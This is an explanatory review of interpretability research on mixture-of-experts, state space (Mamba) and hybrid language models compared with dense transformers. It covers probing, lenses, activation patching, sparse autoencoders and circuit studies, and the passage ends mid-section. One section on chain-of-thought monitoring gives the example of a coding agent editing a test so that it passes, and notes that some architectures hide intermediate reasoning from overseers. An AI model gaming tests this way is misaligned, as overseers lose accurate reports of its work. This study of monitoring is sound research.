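# Interpretability of state space models, mixture-of-experts models and other alternatives to the dense transformer

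## What are the alternatives to a dense transformer, and what does it mean to interpret a network?

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how the network computes later numbers from earlier ones. Developers want to know this so they can trace errors to their causes and check whether a model is pursuing the goals its behaviour suggests. Language models are hard to interpret because nobody programs their behaviour directly. Training adjusts billions of unlabelled numerical weights until the model predicts text well.

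Researchers developed most interpretability methods on the dense transformer, which uses every parameter of every layer to process every token (a word or piece of a word). Many of the largest open models of 2026 use other designs. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only a small part of their weights for each token. State space models (SSMs) replace attention, which lets a transformer look back over the whole text, with a fixed-size summary that they carry forward. Hybrid models combine attention with this kind of summary. Other alternatives include models that loop through the same layers several times, reason in internal vectors or generate text by diffusion, and networks designed to be interpretable.

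### The dense transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update at layer *l* as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

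The attention term moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is $\text{Softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The model has to store the keys and values of all past tokens in a KV cache. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* that this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

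The feed-forward term works on each token alone. In the common SwiGLU form, the layer multiplies its input *x* by two matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the two together entry by entry:

$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x$$

The entries of *h* are the layer's neurons. A third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, converts *h* back into an update of *d* numbers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary.

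Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, one from each component, and much of transformer interpretability relies on this. An analyst can take one contribution and estimate how much it raised or lowered the score of a particular word. The result is approximate because the calculation treats the normalisation step between the sum and the scores as linear.

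### Mixture-of-experts layers

An MoE layer keeps the attention part and swaps the single feed-forward network for *N* smaller ones, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, plus a router. Given an input *x*, the router computes a score for every expert, $s = R(x)$. The layer selects the $N_A$ experts with the highest scores, converts their scores into positive weights $g_i$, and sets $g_i = 0$ for the rest. Its output is

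$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

An expert with weight zero contributes nothing, so the hardware can skip it. An MoE model therefore has two sizes: total parameters, which the hardware must store, and active parameters, which it uses for any one token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an openly developed model with 535 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. Each of the model's MoE layers routes each token to 8 of 384 experts, about 2%. The active share of the whole model is higher, about 4%, because the attention layers and two "shared" experts in each MoE layer run for every token.

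Herbst and colleagues measure routing sparsity by the ratio $N_A/N$, where a smaller value means sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, an older MoE model in their study, has a ratio of 0.25. Newer models tend to have many more experts and activate a smaller fraction of them.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others then learn little. Developers therefore balance the load, for example by penalising uneven use during training, or by slightly lowering the scores of overused experts and raising those of underused ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek combines the two methods in its current models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It relies mainly on score adjustment and adds a slight penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. This matters to an analyst because the choice of expert only partly reflects a token's meaning and also reflects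 load balancing. In the first few layers of the same models, context has no effect on the choice, because DeepSeek assigns experts by a fixed formula from the token's identity number, so the same token always goes to the same experts.

Several recent models also use LatentMoE, which compresses the input before it reaches the experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a test version in which the layer shrinks a vector of 4,096 numbers to 1,024, runs 22 of 512 experts on the shorter vector, and expands the result again. To find what one of these experts adds to the residual stream, researchers have to apply this extra expansion step to its output.

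Most MoE models are transformers with a modified feed-forward layer and an unchanged attention layer. The proper comparison is therefore between MoE transformers and dense transformers, rather than between MoE models and transformers.

### State space models

An SSM changes the other half of the layer, the half that moves information between tokens. It carries a recurrent state *h*, a fixed-size set of numbers, and updates it at each token *t* by a linear rule:

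$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token *t* and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ determines how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out. Engineers have long used equations of this kind in control theory to describe physical systems. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) gives the original continuous form, $h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t)$. Choosing a time step Δ turns this into the step-by-step rule.

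Substituting the rule into itself, from an empty starting state, shows how an earlier token *s* reaches the output at *t*:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\,A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s\,x_s$$

Each earlier token therefore has a coefficient in the current output, somewhat like an attention weight in a transformer. But an SSM cannot look up an earlier token directly. It can use only the information about token *s* that remains after every multiplication by $A$ since that token.

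In the first SSMs for language, *A*, *B* and *C* were the same at every token. Mamba, the best-known family, makes the rule depend on the input. In the first Mamba, which Danielle and Paulo explain in detail in a walkthrough on the forum LessWrong, the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the time step $\Delta_t$ from the current token. It keeps a learned *A* whose entries are all negative, and multiplies the old state by $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, which lies between 0 and 1. If an entry of *A* is −1, the state keeps 99% of its old value at a time step of 0.01, where the new token has little effect, but only 5% at a time step of 3, where the effect is large. Mamba can therefore largely ignore a filler word and discard old information to store a name.

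A Mamba layer first widens the residual vector, from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers in the 370-million-parameter model that Danielle and Paulo use as their example. It then applies a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, and runs the SSM. Finally, it multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token and projects back to 1,024 numbers. The output goes into a residual stream, as in a transformer. An analyst of Mamba can therefore look at both the residual stream and the SSM's state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything up to that token.

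An SSM's state is small and does not grow with the text. Mamba's 2.8-billion-parameter version has 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels, and each channel has a state of 16 numbers, which makes about 5.2 million numbers in all. Pythia-2.8B, the dense transformer that Wang and Reid use as a control, stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each in every one of its 32 layers for every token. It reaches the same total after 32 tokens and keeps growing. The fixed size of an SSM's state saves memory on long texts, but it also limits what the model can recall, since a fixed number of bits cannot hold an unlimited number of exact facts.

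### Hybrids, and what developers build in 2026

Hybrid models address that weakness by adding a few attention layers. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a very small scale. A recurrent network with a state of 64 numbers had an error rate of 0.994 on a test of exact retrieval, and the same network with one attention layer added made no errors. They note that the two networks did not have equal budgets, because the attention layer adds the memory that grows with the input, which the task needs.

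A designer thus chooses separately how information moves between tokens and how each token is processed on its own. Information can move between tokens through attention, recurrence or a combination of the two, and each token can be processed by a dense feed-forward layer or an MoE layer. Every pairing is possible, and recent open-weight models, whose developers publish their layer plans, use most of them.

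The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, covers Google models of up to 31 billion parameters, some with dense feed-forward layers and some with MoE layers. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement recommends the 26-billion-parameter MoE model for fast responses, and the 31-billion-parameter dense model for the best raw quality and as a base for fine-tuning. DeepSeek kept attention and MoE layers but compressed the attention cache to reduce the computation and memory that long texts require. At a length of one million tokens, its larger model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed.

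NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of alternating Mamba-2 and MoE layers, with a few attention layers. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on the largest model, NVIDIA uses MoE layers to improve accuracy per active parameter and Mamba layers to increase speed and shrink the cache. NVIDIA measured Ultra's output speed on long answers at 5.9 times that of GLM-5.1 and 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5, but it ran Ultra on its own serving software and the other two on a different system. NVIDIA's smaller *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which is a convenient size for researchers who want to study the internals of a hybrid.

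Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is another kind of hybrid. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that updates a fixed-size state, as an SSM does. Moonshot's model team credits the new architecture, together with better data and training recipes, for a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous model (Kimi, 2026), so the figure doesn't isolate the architecture's effect. Alibaba's Qwen team chose a similar mixture for Qwen3.8 27B, with three recurrent layers to each attention layer, but kept the feed-forward layers dense.

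The fullest account of such a decision comes from the Marin project, whose team had 768 GPUs from July 2026 and a deadline in December. According to Dial, the dominant consideration was the hardware utilisation that each feature achieved in practice. Stability was nearly as important. Two earlier MoE runs had finished within 1% of their predicted loss, and that evidence would no longer have applied if the team had departed far from their design. The team also wanted a model similar enough to those in the literature that published lessons about later training would carry over. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that one of the earlier MoE runs had achieved a 3.6-fold speedup over the team's dense recipe in practice, and 6.7-fold in theory.

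| Model | Between tokens | Feed-forward layers | Parameters: total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | attention | dense | 31B / 31B | Google |
| Gemma 4 26B | attention | MoE | 26B / 3.8B | Google |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | compressed attention | MoE | 1.6T / 49B | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Marin 535B-A23B | attention | MoE, 8 of 384 experts | 535B / 23B | Dial |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 48 recurrent layers, 16 attention | dense | 27B / 27B | Qwen |
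| Nemotron 3 Ultra | mostly Mamba-2, some attention | MoE, 22 of 512 experts | 550B / 55B | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Kimi K3 | 69 recurrent layers, 24 attention | MoE, 16 of 896 experts | 2.8T / 104B | Kimi |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | SSM only | none | 2.8B / 2.8B | Wang and Reid |

The last row is a research model. Pure SSMs are the best models for studying recurrence in isolation, but the Mamba models that Wang and Reid analyse have 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Large models that use recurrence combine it with attention, and usually with experts as well.

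### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. One neuron might respond to both legal language and the names of birds. Networks would be simplest to interpret if every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one concept.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat.

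For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and a readout along either of the others gives −0.5. A threshold that sets negative numbers to zero removes these false signals, so the network can store three features in two dimensions without error if only one is active at a time. If two are active together at strength 1, they partly cancel, and the readout for each gives only 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare and seldom coincide, as is true of most concepts in a text, but a lot when many are active at once. Three directions cannot all line up with two axes, so at least one neuron has to take part in several features, which makes it polysemantic.

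A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Even if it has enough dimensions to give every feature its own orthogonal direction, those directions can lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to a mixture of features.

Superposition is one reason to expect architecture to affect how easily a network can be interpreted. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so it may need to store fewer features at once. Consistent with this, Herbst and colleagues find that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. Recurrence should, in principle, increase superposition, because a fixed-size state has to hold more information as the text gets longer.

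### The tools

Probing tests whether a model's activations (the internal numbers it produces when it processes a text) contain a particular piece of information. The researcher collects activations, labels each by whether some concept applies, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. If a linear classifier can tell from layer 10 whether a sentence is in French, layer 10 holds that information in an accessible form. The standing objection to all probing is that the model may not use the information the classifier finds.

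k-sparse probing allows the classifier only *k* neurons, and so measures how widely a concept is spread. In the version that Herbst and colleagues use, one computes for every neuron *j* the difference between its average activation with the concept and without it,

$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

keeps the *k* neurons with the largest differences, and trains a logistic regression on those alone. If one neuron is enough to recognise a closing bracket in LaTeX code, the layer has a neuron that comes close to being monosemantic for that concept; if accuracy rises only with 16 or 32 neurons, the concept is smeared across them.

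The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It multiplies the vector *v* from some layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and ranks words by the resulting scores, $v\,W_U$. On a prompt that asks for the capital of France, for example, "Paris" may rank first well before the last layer. The lens works to the extent that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Where the coordinates differ, it can return nonsense even though the vector contains the information.

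Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causes a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks how the output changes. For example, the prompts might ask which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in. If copying a single vector from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that vector carried the fact that determined the answer. A patch can create a combination of activations that would never occur in normal use, so a large effect needs careful interpretation.

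A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. A successful SAE might turn a layer of polysemantic neurons into tens of thousands of features, one of which is active only where the text mentions a certain bridge. Herbst and colleagues complain that training an SAE for every layer takes a great deal of computing. Avoiding that computing is the main practical argument for architectures whose own parts are readable without SAEs.

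A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour, and finding one is the most ambitious kind of result. The textbook example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated phrase. The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second uses those marks to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises that token's score. To establish a circuit, researchers usually combine several of the other tools, using patching to show that the parts they left out do not matter.

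### Reading activations and reading the chain of thought

All these tools work on a model's internal numbers. A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, and reading it takes no mathematics. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and an overseer (a person or another model) can read this chain of thought (CoT). If a coding agent writes that it cannot fix the bug and will edit the test to make it pass, the overseer can stop it before it makes the edit. CoT monitorability is the extent to which reading the CoT lets an overseer predict or detect what a model does.

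Activations are complete and always available to anyone who has the weights, but they are hard to read. A chain of thought is easy to read but may be incomplete or misleading. It is most informative when the model could not have solved the problem without writing the steps down, because then the reasoning has to pass through the text.

An architecture can therefore make a model's internals easier to interpret while making its written reasoning less informative, or the reverse. Replacing feed-forward layers with experts might make neurons easier to interpret without much changing the role of the written reasoning. A looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times, can do more work before it writes anything. Wang and Reid observe that its intermediate results do not appear as steps in the generated text, so an overseer who reads only that text sees fewer of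 them. Hybrids could help or hurt interpretability. NVIDIA chose Mamba layers for reasoning workloads, in which a model writes long chains of thought, and generating text more efficiently is an incentive to write more of it. But the same layers hold information in a recurrent state that most existing tools cannot read. The claim that one design is "more interpretable" than another is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to the internals or the written reasoning.

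### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If a researcher finds cleaner neurons in a certain MoE model than in a certain dense one, the cause may be the architecture, but it may also be the training data, the length of training, the model's size or its general ability. Chen and colleagues write that "released models confound architecture with data, recipe, and scale". Wang and Reid acknowledge the same problem in their own comparisons between models, so they rely mainly on comparisons within a model, between its residual stream and its recurrent state.

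First, training data affects which concepts a model learns to represent. A model trained on more code is more likely to develop neurons for brackets and indentation, and a probe for those concepts will perform well on it whatever its architecture.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It matters for interpretability because a better model may contain more concepts, or sharper ones. If a model cannot do a two-step inference at all, researchers are unlikely to find the intermediate step inside it. But loss figures are comparable only on the same text. In an example Dial gives from Marin's own runs, one MoE model had a lower training loss than another partly because its data contained more code, which is easier to predict.

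Size is hard to match because an MoE model has two sizes, its active parameters and its total parameters. Matching active parameters gives the MoE model far more storage, while matching total parameters gives the dense model far more computation per token. Herbst and colleagues match most of their pairs on active parameters, but they also compare an MoE model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters against a dense model with 7 billion. Doing both is sensible, but it doesn't control for training data, which can differ even between models from one family.

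A researcher comparing two architectures cannot hold everything fixed at once. Models with the same training data and number of parameters will generally end with different losses, and making the losses equal requires training one model for longer or making it larger. Which quantity to let vary depends on the purpose. A developer choosing a design for a fixed budget cares about models of equal cost. Someone who wants to know whether sparse routing by itself produces cleaner neurons would do better to compare models of equal loss, or at least to show that the difference in loss is too small to explain the result.

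Developers already run controlled comparisons to measure performance. To test LatentMoE, NVIDIA trained two models with identical hyperparameters, each with about 8 billion active and 73 billion total parameters, for one trillion tokens. The new layer raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 48.3% to 52.9%. A pair like that would suit an interpretability study very well, but training one is expensive. Academic groups mostly have to choose between small models that they train themselves under controlled conditions and large models whose training they didn't control.

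The tools can also bias the result. Analysts developed them on transformers, where the residual stream and the attention cache hold everything the model carries from one step to the next. A tool for the residual stream, applied unchanged to Mamba, misses whatever is in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid fitted one version of a lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state, then looked for intermediate concepts that they knew the task required. On Mamba-2 the state version did better on all six families of tasks, so the residual version alone would have made the model seem less readable than it is. Their readout of a Nemotron hybrid is also incomplete, because it covers the stream and the state but not the attention cache.

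Researchers can also fail to find something because they look in too few places. SSMs have no attention weights, and Mabrok and Zafari describe analyzing attention weights as inapplicable to them. But the expanded sum given earlier contains a coefficient for every pair of tokens, and researchers can study those coefficients instead.

Comparisons can also be biased in favour of the newer architecture. Herbst and colleagues search for the best place to detect each concept, and in an MoE model they try every expert in every layer. With 48 layers of 128 experts, that gives them 6,144 places to look, compared with 48 wider ones in a dense model of 48 layers. They also test each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, so the router has already done some of the sorting. They disclose this, and there are good reasons for it, but the score measures the expert and the router together.

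Some transformers also depart from the standard design. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them at each layer, with mixing weights that depend on the input. Kimi K3 retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively, whereas a standard transformer adds them all up. The logit lens and related tools rely on a plain sum of contributions, which no longer describes either model exactly, so a tool that works less well on these models may only need adapting. Refitting the tool for each architecture and comparing it with a control that should fail is a partial safeguard. For their control, Wang and Reid shuffled the coordinates of the recurrent state before reading it. On poetry, one of their six tasks, the readout from Mamba-2's unshuffled state scored only 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.052 above the shuffled control.

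## Do the analysis tools built for transformers work on state space models?

Many transformer tools work on attention weights. In an SSM, the coefficients of the expanded sum given earlier can take the place of these weights. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) arranges the coefficients in a matrix, and several later studies build on this work.

Studies that apply transformer tools to SSMs vary in the strength of their evidence. Some researchers changed an activation and measured the effect on the output, which tests causation. Others only observed that an activation correlates with a concept.

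### The hidden attention matrix

For one channel of a Mamba layer and a text of three tokens, the coefficients form a triangular matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ y_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} C_1B_1 & 0 & 0 \\ C_2A_2B_1 & C_2B_2 & 0 \\ C_3A_3A_2B_1 & C_3A_3B_2 & C_3B_3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j*, $C_i\,A_i \cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$, corresponds to the attention from token *i* to token *j*. $C_i$ acts as the query and $B_j$ as the key. The product of the $A$s, which has no equivalent in a standard transformer, measures how much of token *j* remains in the state at token *i*.

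Suppose the state is a single number, $C$ is 1 at every token, $A_2 = 0.9$, $A_3 = 0.5$, and the three values of $B$ are 1, −0.2 and 0.6. The third row of the matrix is then 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9 × 1), −0.1 (0.5 × −0.2) and 0.6. With inputs of 2, 1 and 1, the third output is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. The recurrence gives the same answer, because the matrix is an exact rewriting of the SSM. The state is 2 after the first token, 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 after the second, and 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.6 = 1.4 after the third.

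It still differs from a transformer's attention matrix. The row above contains a negative weight and adds up to 0.95, whereas softmax weights are all positive and add up to 1. There are also far more matrices, one for each number in each channel's state. Mamba-2.8B has 81,920 per layer, while a transformer layer has one per head, usually a few dozen. That is too many to inspect individually, so analysts average them, which can cancel out weights of opposite sign. The matrix also describes only the SSM, not the convolution before it or the gate after it.

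Ali and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether the maps are useful. They gradually blacked out an image, starting with the parts a map ranked as most relevant, and tracked the classifier's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map is good. Accuracy averaged 17.3% for a Mamba classifier and 20.7% for a transformer, which favours the Mamba maps. When they blacked out the least relevant parts first, so that a good map should preserve accuracy, the transformer did better, averaging 40.8% against Mamba's 34.0%. They note that Mamba may be more sensitive to missing patches, and they warn against concluding that either model is more explainable. Because the test changes the image, it shows that the maps point to regions that matter, but it doesn't test any single entry of the matrix.

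Other attribution methods needed more work. Relevance propagation traces a prediction back through the layers to the input. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), it requires special rules for Mamba's activation function, SSM and gate. The paper also reports that there are still few thorough explainability studies of Mamba.

### Lenses, probes and steering

Some tools don't rely on attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools, almost unchanged, on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models.

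The tuned lens corrects the logit lens with a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. On Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV, the tuned lens's predictions of the next token improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer, as they are on transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, the lenses returned the current token instead of a guess at the next one. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, not because it is recurrent. A vector that has hardly changed since the input therefore decodes to the input token.

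To test probing, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data, to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions in prompts that mentioned Alice, where the models answered correctly, and then used the probes to look for the right answers to hard questions in prompts that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer over eleven tasks. On two arithmetic tasks, the probes did little better than chance on either model.

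The third tool was steering, which adds a vector to the model's residual stream and is meant to make a behaviour more likely. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. The vectors for sycophancy and refusal had little or no effect on either model.

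In recurrent models, researchers can also steer the recurrent state, not only the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference for the state and added it once, before the model began its answer, since the state carries it forward. A vector built from an instruction to use French minus one to write in English made a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model tell a story about dogs in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked only slightly better than steering one, perhaps because changing the stream also changes the state.

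Only the steering experiments tested causes. The lens and probe results are correlational.

### Locating facts and cutting connections

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, relied mostly on interventions. They compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". They used activation patching, with Pelé in place of Jordan in the second prompt, and measured how much of the original answer's probability each activation restored:

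$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that a single activation restored the answer completely. Across 400 facts, the same two places mattered in Mamba as in transformers: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers.

Mamba's components matched those of a transformer less well. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers have most of their effect at the first of these places, the subject, and attention has most of its effect at the second. Mamba's SSM behaved like attention, but none of Mamba's components had a strong effect only at the subject. The output projection, the matrix that writes the layer's result into the residual stream, had strong effects at both places.

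Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method that makes a simple change to one weight matrix so that, for example, the model names England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. In a transformer, ROME changes a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so they tried editing each of the three projection matrices in a Mamba layer, using 2,000 facts. Edits to all three worked across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best. Edits to the gate's projection failed abruptly at some middle layers.

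They had more trouble with attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two tokens by setting an attention weight to zero. The convolution and the nonlinear function that follows it made it hard to remove just one token's contribution to another, so they instead blocked a token's influence on all later tokens, which is much less precise.

A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut single connections between tokens by setting entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly. In every model, cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers made the correct answer less likely. GPT-2 relied on the words for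 the relation ("is owned by") in its early layers, whereas the SSMs did so in their later layers. Unlike the SSMs, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was.

Cutting the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. This is hard to explain, and Endy and colleagues leave it to future work. Removing information should not normally make a model certain of the right answer, so the cut may be producing activations that never occur in ordinary use.

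SSMs also allow a kind of knockout that transformers do not. Each channel decays at its own rate, so Endy and colleagues could cut only the slow channels or only the fast ones. Cutting the slowest third had about the same effect as cutting every channel, while cutting the fastest third had almost none. Facts about the subject therefore seem to travel through the channels with the longest memory.

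### Circuits and the off-by-one motif

The convolution, which had complicated knockout, also mattered in the search for circuits. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers, numbered from 0. In their task, the first sentence might say that Ann, Bob and Carl went to a shop, and the second begin "Carl and Ann gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Bob", the only name missing from the second sentence. The model gave the correct name about 96% of the time.

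They replaced each layer's input with the input from a prompt containing a different name, and the replacements at layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then blocked the movement of task-relevant information between tokens in every layer, and unblocked layers one by one until accuracy recovered to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they had to unblock. They had to unblock layer 0 in only 18% of cases, so it seems to process each token on its own.

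Patching inside layer 39 showed that the convolution moves each name one position forward, so the SSM receives the name at the next token. To test their account, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the SSM inputs for each name at this shifted position. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model's answer switched to the new name more than 95% of the time.

They also adapted edge attribution patching, an automated method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers matters. After further pruning, the remaining connections were enough to solve 88% of new prompts. The method finds connections but doesn't show what they do, and what happens in the layers before layer 39 is still largely unexplained.

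*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found the same shift in a different model and task. The task was to continue a repeated phrase. After seeing A followed by B, Mamba-130M predicts B when A comes up again. Transformers do this with the pair of attention heads described earlier. In Mamba, patching pointed to the recurrent state of layer 17 of 24. The convolution combines A and B at the token after B, the SSM stores the combination there, and the model retrieves it at the second A. Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif. The architecture doesn't require it, because the SSM could store B immediately, and neither group knows why it develops.

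The motif changes where an analyst should intervene. Patching layer 39's SSM at the name's own position would miss the name. Endy and colleagues cut the hidden attention from a subject's own tokens, but this may remove less than it appears to, because information about the subject's last token can enter the state one position later.

### Do SSMs and transformers learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues also compared the concepts that the two architectures represent. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activation correlated best with it over a million tokens of text. These best matches had an average correlation of 0.681.

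That number would mean little alone, because a search through almost 600,000 candidates will always turn up some correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with other pairs:

| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features | about 0.2 or less |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M from another random seed | 0.725 |
| A second SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

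Switching to Mamba lowered the match only slightly more than retraining the same transformer from a different random seed did. The result was similar at 2.8 billion parameters, with 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for the other Pythia. RWKV matched Pythia less closely, at 0.61.

Features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark matched best. Abstract features matched less well, but two features for the same abstract concept can respond with different strengths to different examples, which lowers their correlation, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

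In a September 2026 paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M over ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a close counterpart in Pythia.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Nagaraj and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active on each token. They then divided the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was:

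$$J(m,p) = \frac{|a_m \cap a_p|}{|a_m \cup a_p|}$$

Identical features score 1, but the best matches all scored between 0.234 and 0.412. The researchers chose 0.35 as the threshold for a close counterpart after seeing that range. The two features in the best-matched pair were both active on only 41% of the tokens where either was active.

They also had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. A good SAE's features are active far less often, so chance overlap should be lower, but choosing the best of 32,768 candidates raises it again. The contrast with the earlier study is also puzzling, because Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for more than a quarter of Pythia's features. Most of these were simple features, which ought to overlap strongly on this measure too.

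Nagaraj and colleagues also hypothesize, based on the few features that fell below the threshold, that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine rare formatting signals. This would fit the expectation that recurrence increases superposition. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title, while its nearest Pythia counterpart responded only to the line break after a time in a table. But a single pair of features can't settle the question. Their Mamba SAE also had only 12,288 features, against 32,768 for Pythia, and a smaller dictionary can produce mixed features too.

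Both SAE comparisons are correlational, because neither group switched off matched features to test whether they had the same function in the two models. A finance study illustrates the danger of relying on correlations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a six-layer Mamba that had learned from about 21 years of stock market data. They showed that previously reported features for rising, falling and flat markets were an artefact of contaminated labels. Only a modest set of features remained after their controls.

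### Activation subspace bottlenecks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues used interpretability to improve SSMs' performance. They worked mainly on Mamba-130M, the same small model that Wang and colleagues had studied.

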